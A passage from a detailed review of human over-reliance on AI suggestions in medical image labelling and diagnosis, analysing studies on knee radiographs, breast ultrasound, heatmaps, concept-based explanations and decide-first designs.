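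The 50 images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public repository of knee images graded on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The grade depends largely on bony spurs and on how far the gap between the bones has narrowed. The repository labelled 25 of the images grade 0 and 25 grade 2 or above. The researchers left out grade 1 because it is too ambiguous to count as either arthritis or no arthritis. They had trained the classifier on other images from the same repository. They chose the 50 so that the classifier labelled 35 correctly, missed arthritis in eight and wrongly reported it in seven. An annotator who accepted every proposed label would therefore have scored 70%.

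With the classifier, each image took five steps:

1. The student ticked the features they could see, such as bony spurs.
2. They chose "arthritis" or "no arthritis".
3. They rated their own confidence on a seven-point scale.
4. The screen then showed the model's label, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap over the radiograph.
5. The student kept or changed the diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

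### A confidence score that is easy to misread

The number on the screen was not the model's probability that its label was right. If p is the probability the model gave to arthritis, the interface showed:

score = |2p − 1|

The confidence score measures how far the model's probability p is from 0.5, where the model favours neither label and the score is 0%.

| p | Proposed label | Model's probability for that label | Score shown |
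|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Arthritis | 95% | 90% |
| 0.6 | Arthritis | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | No arthritis | 70% | 40% |

A student who took "20%" to mean that the model's label had a 20% chance of being right would think the opposite label had an 80% chance, and would reverse the model's label. If the model were well calibrated, its label would be right 60% of the time, so reversing it would usually be a mistake. Students could make the same mistake with any score below 50%, even though a score just below 50% means the label has an almost 75% chance of being right.

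Baltay and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but they did not test how the students read the number or whether the model was calibrated. It would affect people who apply a cut-off, but not the sorting of labels by confidence. Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment accepted answers with confidence above about 80%. On this scale, the same cut-off would require a probability of 90%.

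### Two sets of reference labels

Measured against the repository's labels, the classifier helped the students, who scored 60.4% alone and 65.3% with it. They would have scored higher still by accepting every label it proposed.

Baltay and colleagues then had a panel regrade the images. One radiologist and two residents (doctors training in the specialty) worked independently, without seeing the repository's labels, the model's predictions or the students' answers, and then met to settle their disagreements. The panel gave grade 1 to 23 of the 50 images, of which 14 were labelled healthy in the repository and nine were labelled arthritic. Early signs of the disease are subtle, and a yes-or-no question has no obviously right answer for a knee with a possible spur. Baltay and colleagues therefore left these 23 images out of the main analysis.

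| Reference labels | Images | Students alone | Students with the classifier | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 77.8% |

The gain on the 27 clear images was not statistically significant in the main model (p = 0.178). The scores in the second row are high partly because 21 of the 27 knees had arthritis, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. The students detected hardly any more of the arthritic knees with the classifier (80.7%) than without it (79.9%). They correctly labelled more of the healthy knees with it (81.4%, compared with 72.9%), but there were only six healthy knees.

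A gain that is significant on 50 images and not on 27 may just reflect the smaller number. The estimated effects are in fact close, with odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16. Because the students answered before seeing the model's label, Baltay and colleagues could also count how often they changed their minds, which is a more sensitive test:

| Images | Reference labels | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
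|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 184 | 59 | +4.9 points |
| The 23 doubtful ones | Repository | 116 | 26 | +7.7 points |
| The 27 clear ones | Repository | 68 | 33 | +2.5 points |
| The 27 clear ones | Panel | 61 | 40 | +1.5 points |

The classifier helped students a little on the clear images, even when their answers were scored against the panel's labels (p = 0.046). But most of its apparent benefit came from the images the panel could not classify, where it moved students towards the repository's labels, which it had been trained on.

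That could be real help, since students need support most on difficult images and the repository's readers may have been right about them. It could also be circular, as when Schroeder and colleagues tested a model against labels it had influenced. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images, the benefit vanished if they counted the doubtful ones as healthy (odds ratio 1.02) and was small and not significant if they counted them as arthritic (1.11). Whether the classifier helped with these images depends on where one draws the line between a healthy and a diseased knee, which can't be determined from the students' answers.

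### How many wrong labels the students kept

Measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% by the repository's labels to 7.8% by the panel's. These are shares of all decisions, including those where the model was right. Dividing by the number of decisions where its label was wrong gives undercorrection. Baltay and colleagues report enough to calculate it under four scoring rules:

| Reference labels | Wrong proposed labels | Wrong labels kept | Undercorrection (calculated) |
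|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, 50 images | 8 missed cases, 7 false alarms | about 398 of 765 | 52% |
| Panel, doubtful images dropped | 6 missed cases | about 107 of 306 | 35% |
| Panel, doubtful images count as healthy | 6 missed cases, 9 false alarms | 354 of 765 | 46% |
| Panel, doubtful images count as arthritic | 20 missed cases | 533 of 1,020 | 52% |

The students' decisions are the same throughout, yet they kept anywhere from a third to a half of the wrong labels.

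Dropping the doubtful images accounted for half of the fall in over-reliance, bringing it down to 11.4% even when measured against the repository's labels. The rest came from five images that were labelled healthy in the repository but that the panel judged arthritic. The model had proposed "arthritis" for three of them, and students had agreed with it 101 times. Those 101 decisions counted as over-reliance under the repository's labels but as correct under the panel's. For the other two images, 51 decisions changed from correct to over-reliance.

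The kind of error the students seemed prone to accept also depended on how the doubtful images were counted. With those images dropped, every wrong label the students kept was a missed case of arthritis, but the model had labelled none of the six healthy knees arthritic, so there were no false alarms to accept. Counting the doubtful images as healthy turns nine of the model's positive labels into false alarms, which account for 247 of the 354 errors the students kept. Counting them as arthritic makes every error a missed case again. Baltay and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the students were more prone to accept one kind of error than the other.

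The relationship between students' personalities and their accuracy also seemed to depend on which labels were used to score them. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the repository's labels, but the association was reversed and no longer significant when they were scored against the panel's.

The panel was not necessarily right where it differed from the repository, because its three readers agreed poorly before their meeting. Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's but for more than two people, was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.38 corresponds to about 69% agreement. *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* (2017) puts the usual kappa on this grading scale at 0.5 to 0.8, and *An AI System for Continuous Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading* (2024)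 mentions 0.51 as a low value, though studies calculate kappa in different ways.

The panel also gave higher grades than the repository on average, so it may have been more inclined to see disease. Because it settled disagreements by discussion, images with identical sets of individual grades sometimes received different final grades. The experiment shows that two defensible sets of expert labels lead to different conclusions about the same annotators. To interpret an undercorrection rate for a task like this, readers need to know how often the experts agreed.

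### Agreeing with the model without relying on it

When students ended up agreeing with a wrong label from the model, they had usually made the same mistake before seeing it. Judged by the repository's labels, they ended up agreeing with a wrong label about 398 times but abandoned a right answer only 59 times in the whole experiment, so in at least 339 cases they had already made the mistake themselves. Judged by the panel's labels, the same was true of at least 67 out of 107 cases.

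*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that such agreement is not evidence of reliance. Making annotators more suspicious of the model therefore won't prevent many of these errors. Annotators need to get better at reading the image, or see evidence that changes their own opinion.

The heatmap might have supplied such evidence, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it did, because the label, the score and the heatmap always appeared together. Any benefit or harm could have come from the label alone, and the misleading score may have cancelled out some benefit from the heatmap. The feature checklist seems to have made no difference by itself, because the students' first answers in the assisted session were as accurate as their answers in the unassisted session (both 60.4%, measured against the repository's labels).

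A larger experiment did test the heatmap separately. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The model labelled ten correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw its label and a confidence score, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

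| Added to the label and score | Change in accuracy when the label was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Reason written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The heatmap made almost no difference in either direction. The task was diagnostic, but an untrained person making a yes-or-no judgement about an image is very close to what the students did, so this result is the best available guess at what the heatmap contributed to their results. The written reasons were worse for catching errors than no explanation, and the difference was statistically significant. They often cited standard warning signs, such as an irregular border, that were only partly visible in the photograph.

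Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a skin disease without a list to choose from, and found that wrong suggestions hardly lowered their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much.

### Asking for a judgement first

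The students had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the model's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts people's habit of accepting a suggestion and makes them think. It is attractive for labelling because it needs no new explanation method and should protect annotators from anchoring on the proposed label. The students followed this order in all their assisted work, so their results don't show whether it helped.

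The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph. The screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive person could notice that, say, the rice was missing.

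Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
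| Found the ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the suggestion was right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Found it overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people much better at catching errors, but they still caught far fewer than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve. The third row suggests that this is because people also ignored some correct suggestions, which offset their gains on the wrong ones. That row assumes that the published averages can be combined directly.

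That trade-off could still be a good one for a labelling project worried about inherited errors. But the result is weaker evidence for deciding first than people often assume. The table pools the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so a 30-second delay may work as well as asking people to answer first.

Participants also did best on wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, when the suggestion was wrong, the other half of the sample improved nearly as much at finding the ingredient, from 9% to 26%. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

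### What happens when specialists decide first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) directly compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist marked which of 33 findings were present in 40 radiographs of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's labels and confidence scores from the start, and eight saw them only after giving provisional answers. Their employer was already using the model to help radiologists label training data, so the setting is close to pre-annotation.

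The radiologists who answered first marked 65% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags immediately. They agreed less partly because they rejected more wrong flags. On the findings with the most dependable reference labels, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96%. With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain, but they are in the same directions as in the experiment with meals.

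The AI labelled 94% of all findings correctly, so even small losses on correct labels add up. If the same gaps applied to 1,000 proposed labels, annotators who decided first would correct two or three more of the 60 wrong labels but make mistakes on about 19 more of the 940 correct ones. If the model were right only half the time, deciding first would prevent more errors than it caused. A project should therefore know roughly how accurate its model is before adopting the practice.

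People also tend to stick to their first answer. After seeing the AI's labels, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. This tendency seems to depend on confidence. In a small exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that among 27 people who disagreed with an AI, those more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, whether or not it was right. Answering first therefore makes annotators less likely to accept good suggestions as well as bad ones, unless their confidence reliably indicates whether they or the AI is right.

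In two trials of diagnosis, Xu and colleagues had half of their participants decide before seeing the AI's answer, while the other half saw it first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was the same with either order, both for lay people and for physicians. Among lay people, more of those who saw the AI's answer first misdiagnosed both cases that the AI got wrong, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for their backgrounds. The paper's recommendation that clinicians always decide first is stronger than this evidence supports.

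In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, which was again not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better. But the AI was accurate on these cases, and the scores don't separate its good advice from its bad advice, so the trial provides little evidence about catching errors.

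The physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In 48% of a sample of those cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses then appeared in the AI's own list, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A labelling tool could easily have the same problem. If it asks for the annotator's answer first, it should compute the proposed label without access to that answer, or the second opinion may partly repeat the first.

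The main drawback of deciding first is probably that it takes longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear increase in time, but both of their groups had to work through a long list of findings anyway. In ordinary pre-annotation, an annotator can accept a good label with one click, and asking for an independent answer loses much of the time this saves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only for the few cases where it is likely to change the outcome.

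A project could also ask annotators to label a random sample of items before seeing the model's suggestions. Those labels would help it measure how much the suggestions influence annotators and find reference labels worth rechecking. Baltay and colleagues convened their panel after noticing that the repository's labels, the model's output and the students' collective answers disagreed on the same group of images.

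## Breast ultrasound and other imaging: explanations in clinical terms

A heatmap can mark the edge of a breast lesion, but the reviewer has to guess whether the model reacted to the edge being blurred, jagged or merely dark. Two other kinds of explanation are meant to resolve this ambiguity. A concept-based explanation names the findings that led to the label, such as "irregular shape" or "spiculated margin" (an edge with spikes). An example-based explanation shows other images for comparison, either similar cases or altered versions of the image under review.

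Researchers have tested explanations based on examples or named concepts far less often than heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and related displays appeared in 37 of them, examples in 11 and named concepts in six. Most of this work concerns diagnosis, not dataset labelling.

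### Findings that a reviewer can correct

The most direct concept-based design is the concept bottleneck. The network first estimates which findings are present in the image, and then computes the label from those estimates alone. An invented model for breast lesions might use two findings, each counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = −2 + 1.5 × irregular shape + 2.5 × spiculated margin

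probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If the model reports both findings, the score is 2 and the probability of cancer is 88%. A reviewer who sees a smooth margin in the image can set the margin finding to 0, which a heatmap over the same margin wouldn't allow. The score then drops to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the proposed label changes from malignant to benign.

Checking the named findings against the image exposes an error only if one of the findings is wrong. Some benign lesions have blurred margins, so a reviewer may confirm that the margin is blurred and then accept a wrong label of cancer. The reviewer also needs to know that the label depends on the findings. A concept bottleneck guarantees this for its last step, which computes the label from the findings, but a model that lists findings next to a separately computed label does not.

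Another method, TCAV, measures how strongly a concept chosen by the developers influences a network's predictions. It might show that spiculated margins generally make the network more likely to predict "malignant". This is useful for judging the network, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether the lesion on the screen has such a margin.

### Similar cases and altered images

Suppose a model labels a lesion benign and shows the five past cases it treats as most similar, each with a diagnosis from a biopsy. The reviewer can check whether the lesions look alike. If three of the five were cancers, the label is doubtful however confident the model is. The reviewer loses this signal if the software shows only cases that share the proposed label. In Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment, people who saw only same-label cases lost slightly more accuracy on wrong labels than people who saw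 no examples.

An altered image, or counterfactual, shows a small change that would reverse the model's answer. If a network diagnoses pneumonia, software might generate a version of the radiograph in which a cloudy patch of lung has cleared and the network no longer diagnoses it. The reviewer can see what changed as well as where. If the two images differed only in the density of the collarbones, as they might for the biased model that Jabbour's team built, the reviewer would have good reason to distrust the label. However, the software may alter several things at once, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

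Some methods instead trace a prediction back to the training images that influenced it most. This could be particularly useful in a labelling project, because a reviewer who finds a wrong label on one of those images can correct it and may also have found the cause of a wrong prediction.

### A breast ultrasound model that uses radiologists' terms

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, built a model called IBUS around BI-RADS, the system that radiologists used to grade mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. For ultrasound, BI-RADS also supplies standard descriptors:

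| Property of the lesion | Some of the descriptors |
|---|---|
| Shape | Round, oval, irregular |
| Orientation | Parallel, not parallel |
| Margin | Circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct, angular, spiculated |
| Echo pattern | Hypoechoic (dark), hyperechoic (bright), heterogeneous |
| Tissue behind the lesion | Shadowing, enhancement |
| Calcifications | None, inside the mass, outside the mass |

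Although its design centres on these terms, IBUS doesn't report them to the radiologist as an explanation. The radiologist enters the descriptors, and the model uses them together with the image:

1. One network converts the image into numbers, and another does the same for the descriptors.
2. The model links the two, so that "indistinct", for example, directs attention to the lesion's edge.
3. It assigns the lesion to one of six risk groups and looks up the BI-RADS grades of the most similar reference cases in that group.
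4. It computes a probability of cancer.

The radiologist then sees the probability, three likely grades and a heatmap.

On 14 datasets that the researchers had not used to develop the model, IBUS reached an AUC of 0.824. When they retrained it without the margin descriptors, the AUC fell to 0.781, the largest drop for any property. Removing the single word "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability by 0.744 for one cancer, and removing "hypoechoic" raised it by 0.333 for one benign lesion, which made the prediction wrong.

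This dependence is a problem if the model is meant to be an independent check. A radiologist who mistakes a blurred margin for a sharp one may diagnose the lesion as benign, and passing the same mistake to the model makes it more likely to give the same diagnosis. Everett and colleagues found a similar effect when GPT-4 was given the physicians' diagnoses before producing its own.

### Eight radiologists, with and without IBUS

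Four junior and four senior radiologists each assessed 300 cases, first alone and then, more than two weeks later, with IBUS. Pathology had confirmed every diagnosis, so the reference labels didn't rest on anyone's reading of an image, as those for the knee radiographs did. The published rates imply 156 cancers and 144 benign lesions, which gives these averages:

| | IBUS alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with IBUS |
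|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.6% | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| Specificity | 70.8% | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Cancers missed (calculated) | 24 | 50 | 41 |
| False alarms (calculated) | 42 | 24 | 24 |

With IBUS, each radiologist missed about nine fewer cancers on average, without raising more false alarms. Sensitivity rose most among the junior radiologists, from 62.3% to 70.2%.

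The totals also give a minimum for how often the radiologists rejected the model's advice. With IBUS, they still missed an average of 41 cancers. The model had missed at most 24 of those, so the radiologists called at least 17 lesions benign that it had correctly identified as cancer. They raised only 24 false alarms, so they also overruled at least 18 of the model's 42. The averages don't show how often they caught the cancers that the model missed.

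The heatmap's contribution is unknown because no group saw the predictions without it. In the assisted session, the radiologists also looked at each case for a second time and had to describe the lesion systematically, and either of these could have helped by itself.

IBUS's predicted grade and its probability of cancer sometimes conflict, as when it assigns grade 2, which means benign, but gives a probability above 50%. Such a conflict can serve as a warning without a heatmap, and software could automatically send these cases to a reviewer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this would prevent errors.

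### When the heatmap looked wrong

The radiologists also judged how well each heatmap covered the lesion. Zhong and colleagues describe eight controversial cases in detail:

| IBUS's diagnosis | Was it right? | Radiologists' view of the heatmap | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Yes | 7 of 8: wrong region | 7 kept "benign", 1 switched to "malignant" |
| Malignant | Yes | All: wrong region | All 4 junior readers switched to "malignant" |
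| Malignant | Yes | All: wrong region | 4 switched to "malignant" |
| Benign | Yes | All: wrong region | 3 switched to "benign" |
| Benign | Yes | All: wrong region | 3 switched to "benign" |
| Malignant | No | 6 of 8: wrong region | 6 kept "benign", 2 switched to "malignant" |
| Benign | No | All: relevant region | 6 kept "malignant" |
| Benign | Yes | All: relevant region | 5 kept "malignant" |

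In the first case, IBUS found a cancer, but seven of the eight radiologists rejected the finding. The heatmap may have led them to do so by making good advice look unreliable. But those seven had already called the lesion benign, and people often keep their first answer, so they might have rejected the advice even without a heatmap.

In six of these cases, most radiologists thought the heatmap marked the wrong region, but the model's diagnosis was right in five of them. Rejecting all six diagnoses because of their heatmaps would have removed one error but discarded five correct diagnoses. The researchers picked these cases because they were controversial, so the ratio can't be generalized to ordinary cases. One possible reason the model can be right when its heatmap looks wrong is that IBUS also relies on the descriptors, whose influence a heatmap over the image can't show.

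Zhong and colleagues suggest that the radiologists used the heatmaps as a safeguard, and they write in their discussion that every change of grade occurred where the heatmap marked a relevant region. Their cases contradict this, since several readers changed both their diagnosis and their grade after judging the heatmap wrong. In a supplementary caption, they write more cautiously that few changes occurred with poor heatmaps. But most heatmaps were at least moderately good, so most changes would have occurred with good ones anyway.

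The radiologists also reviewed the descriptors and replaced those they considered inaccurate. Running IBUS again with the corrections improved its performance for some readers and worsened it for others, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust to disagreement about descriptors, which is an advantage in a clinic where radiologists often disagree. The result also means that correcting the descriptors wasn't a dependable way to correct the diagnosis, although the ability to do this is the main attraction of a concept bottleneck for a reviewer.

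### What the other imaging studies measured

IBUS is one system tested with eight readers, so the wider literature should be a better guide. For each outcome, Ud Din and colleagues counted the studies that had measured it explicitly and recorded the direction of the result:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
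| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means that explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions uncritically, which is what a labelling project needs to know. Only six studies tested this explicitly, and two of them found a benefit. By contrast, in 20 of 22 studies, clinicians considered explanations useful. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the review rates most of them at high risk of bias.

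More trust counts as a positive result in this table, although the less trusting participants in Pafla and colleagues' experiment generally did better.

Ratings of usefulness may not indicate whether clinicians look at the explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin with simulated sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and could revise them after seeing advice from a fictional AI. The advice was sometimes unsafe and appeared beside four explanations, including similar training cases and a chart of the most important patient data.

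The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it. They looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations increased from 75 to 94, but Nagendran and colleagues had too few participants to establish that difference. The physicians seem to have noticed unsafe advice mainly by looking at the recommended dose, though the study doesn't rule out that the explanations helped too.

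The training cases received the lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4. This is a reason for caution about example-based explanations, although treatment histories on a crowded screen are harder to compare than two images.

### How many wrong predictions did clinicians accept?

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two studies with a negative safety result. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each read records of ten COVID-19 patients, with a prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed. They saw three explanations for every patient: a bar chart of important features made with a method called SHAP, a decision tree, and a diagram of probabilities. The first five predictions were right and the last five were wrong.

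Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians complied with 86% of the wrong predictions, but in the original paper, 86% is the average over all predictions, right and wrong. Out of 100 answers, the clinicians agreed with the model 86 times. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, so undercorrection was at least 72%, which is still very high.

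Some of that agreement may have been reasonable, because the reference label was whether the hospital had admitted the patient during the pandemic, and doctors could fairly disagree with some of those decisions. Interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that the wrongly predicted cases were borderline. Seeing five correct predictions first may also have built trust. Because nobody worked without explanations, Bergomi and colleagues can't say whether explanations made the problem worse.

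Clinicians preferred the bar chart overall, largely because it was simple. The two clinicians interviewed spent about 17 seconds on it and more than 30 on the decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues think the extra effort of reading the tree might reduce over-reliance, but the experiment couldn't test this because the clinicians saw all three explanations before answering.

### Adding the explanation after the prediction

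Measuring what an explanation adds requires comparing it with the prediction alone. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* with 35 neurosurgeons and trainees, most of whom assessed all 25 brain MRI scans. For each scan, participants classified the tumour as either a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type, or a lower-grade one. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap.

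The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen SmoothGrad, which their tests found most faithful to the model. Counts in the paper make it possible to separate the right predictions from the wrong ones:

| | Alone | With the prediction | With the prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Right when the AI was right (670 decisions, calculated) | 86% | 91% | 92% |
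| Right when the AI was wrong (89 decisions, calculated) | 56% | 47% | 48% |

The AI's prediction significantly raised the doctors' overall accuracy, but the heatmap did not. When the AI was wrong, its prediction made the doctors less accurate, and the heatmap barely helped. After seeing the heatmap, they corrected three AI errors they had accepted but accepted two they had caught.

The last row covers only three scans, and the researchers question the reference label for one of the wrongly predicted scans, so the counts can't give a reliable rate of undercorrection. Still, they show little sign that the heatmap helped doctors notice errors.

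The doctors also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. One heatmap for a wrong prediction averaged 6.65, while one for a correct prediction averaged 3.13. A doctor who relied on these ratings would have trusted the wrong prediction and doubted the correct one. Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features, which is an argument for concept-based explanations.

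Ud Din and colleagues count this experiment among the 23 with positive effects on diagnostic decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. Unless the other positive studies also tested predictions without explanations, the count is better evidence that AI assistance helps than that explanations do.

Explanations also showed no benefit in an experiment with medical geneticists. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 specialists tried to recognise genetic syndromes in 18 photographs of faces. After giving a first answer, 18 specialists saw only the AI's predictions, and the other 13 also saw heatmaps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

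| | Prediction only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Change in confidence when the AI was wrong (five-point scale) | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Geneticists who saw explanations accepted nearly the same number of errors as those who didn't, though their confidence fell somewhat more. If larger experiments confirmed this, a labelling project could ask annotators to rate their confidence and have a second person check the labels they rated with low confidence, including those they hadn't changed.

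Sümer and colleagues also report that participants welcomed the predictions but were sceptical of the explanations, yet Ud Din and colleagues describe the response to the heatmaps as favourable. This discrepancy and the misreported 86% are reasons to treat the review's counts as approximate.

The review also describes a hospital that gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's readings of chest radiographs for signs of COVID-19, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, during routine care. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. If they ignored the system, they avoided its errors but also gained nothing from its correct answers. Laboratory experiments, in which participants know that researchers want them to consider the AI's advice, may overstate both the benefits and the harms of that advice.

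### Do examples and named findings work better?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and concepts look more promising than heatmaps. Both of the positive safety results came from example-based designs, and Cabitza was the first author of both:

- In a 2024 study with 16 clinicians, the system showed similar cases in place of a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, particularly among specialists.
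- In a 2025 study with ten clinicians, the system presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Accuracy improved, and clinicians became better at judging when to trust the AI.

Ud Din and colleagues think these designs work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted region. That is plausible, and it fits Fok and Weld's view that choosing between labels requires evidence about each. But a two-point rise in overall accuracy is weak evidence that clinicians caught more errors.

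In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, most physicians who saw typical radiographs still erred when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Those radiographs, like the examples in the melanoma experiment, illustrated only the proposed label. Examples may therefore help only when they also illustrate alternative labels, though no experiment described here directly compared examples with and without alternatives.

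Ud Din and colleagues call one experiment the strongest evidence for example-based methods. In it, 118 people with no medical training rated altered images higher than two kinds of heatmap for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the experiment didn't measure error detection.

Most of the evidence for named findings also concerns clinicians' opinions. In six hospitals, 46 clinicians found explanations of fetal ultrasound scans, such as whether anatomical landmarks were visible, useful in about three quarters of cases. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, while seven in a separate study responded well to named findings and graded lesions more accurately. The two groups used different systems, so the type of explanation may not account for the difference.

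One of the six safety studies tested named attributes together with typical examples. These explanations made its six readers more confident whether the model was right or wrong. This result is evidence against named attributes and examples, although the review discusses it as evidence against heatmaps. In a larger experiment outside the review's main analysis, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions on mammograms. Adding numerical attributes to heatmaps did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

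### Replacing good explanations with nonsense

If reviewers check explanations carefully, a nonsensical one should make them suspicious. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight clinicians who chose insulin doses for hospital patients. The clinicians decided alone, then with an AI-recommended dose, and then with that dose and a list of the factors behind it. Three specialists supplied the reference doses for 40 cases.

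| | Alone | With the dose | With the dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Adding an explanation to the recommendation had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of clinicians' doses, but their confidence rose at each step, including when they saw the explanation.

For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with the wrong effect. The explanations then helped less and sometimes did harm, especially for junior doctors, so the clinicians must have been paying some attention to the content. But the "benefit" score combines accuracy with confidence, so a lower score could mean that clinicians sensibly lost confidence after reading nonsense or that they mistakenly switched to a worse dose.

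The experimenters had also added rules that made the good explanations agree with medical knowledge, and this could hide errors. Experts judged 74.3% of the listed factors to be fully correct after the change, up from 52.5%. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a dose was cut from 6 units to 3. The original explanation listed this as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense, and the revised one listed it as a reason to raise the dose.

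The rules changed the explanation but not the model that recommended the dose. If the original explanation was inaccurate, the rules fixed it. But if the model had misinterpreted the rise in blood sugar, the rules removed the one sign that could have alerted a doctor. A reviewer can't use explanations that always make medical sense to tell which recommendations are wrong.

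## Text classification: labels explained by the language model that chose them

Language models can write a fluent, sensible-sounding reason for almost any label. In text classification, the same model often proposes the label and explains it, so an annotator who reads both still has only one source.

### Why the order of label and reason matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the instructions, the text to be labelled and everything the model has written so far. If the prompt asks for the label first, the probability of a particular answer is:

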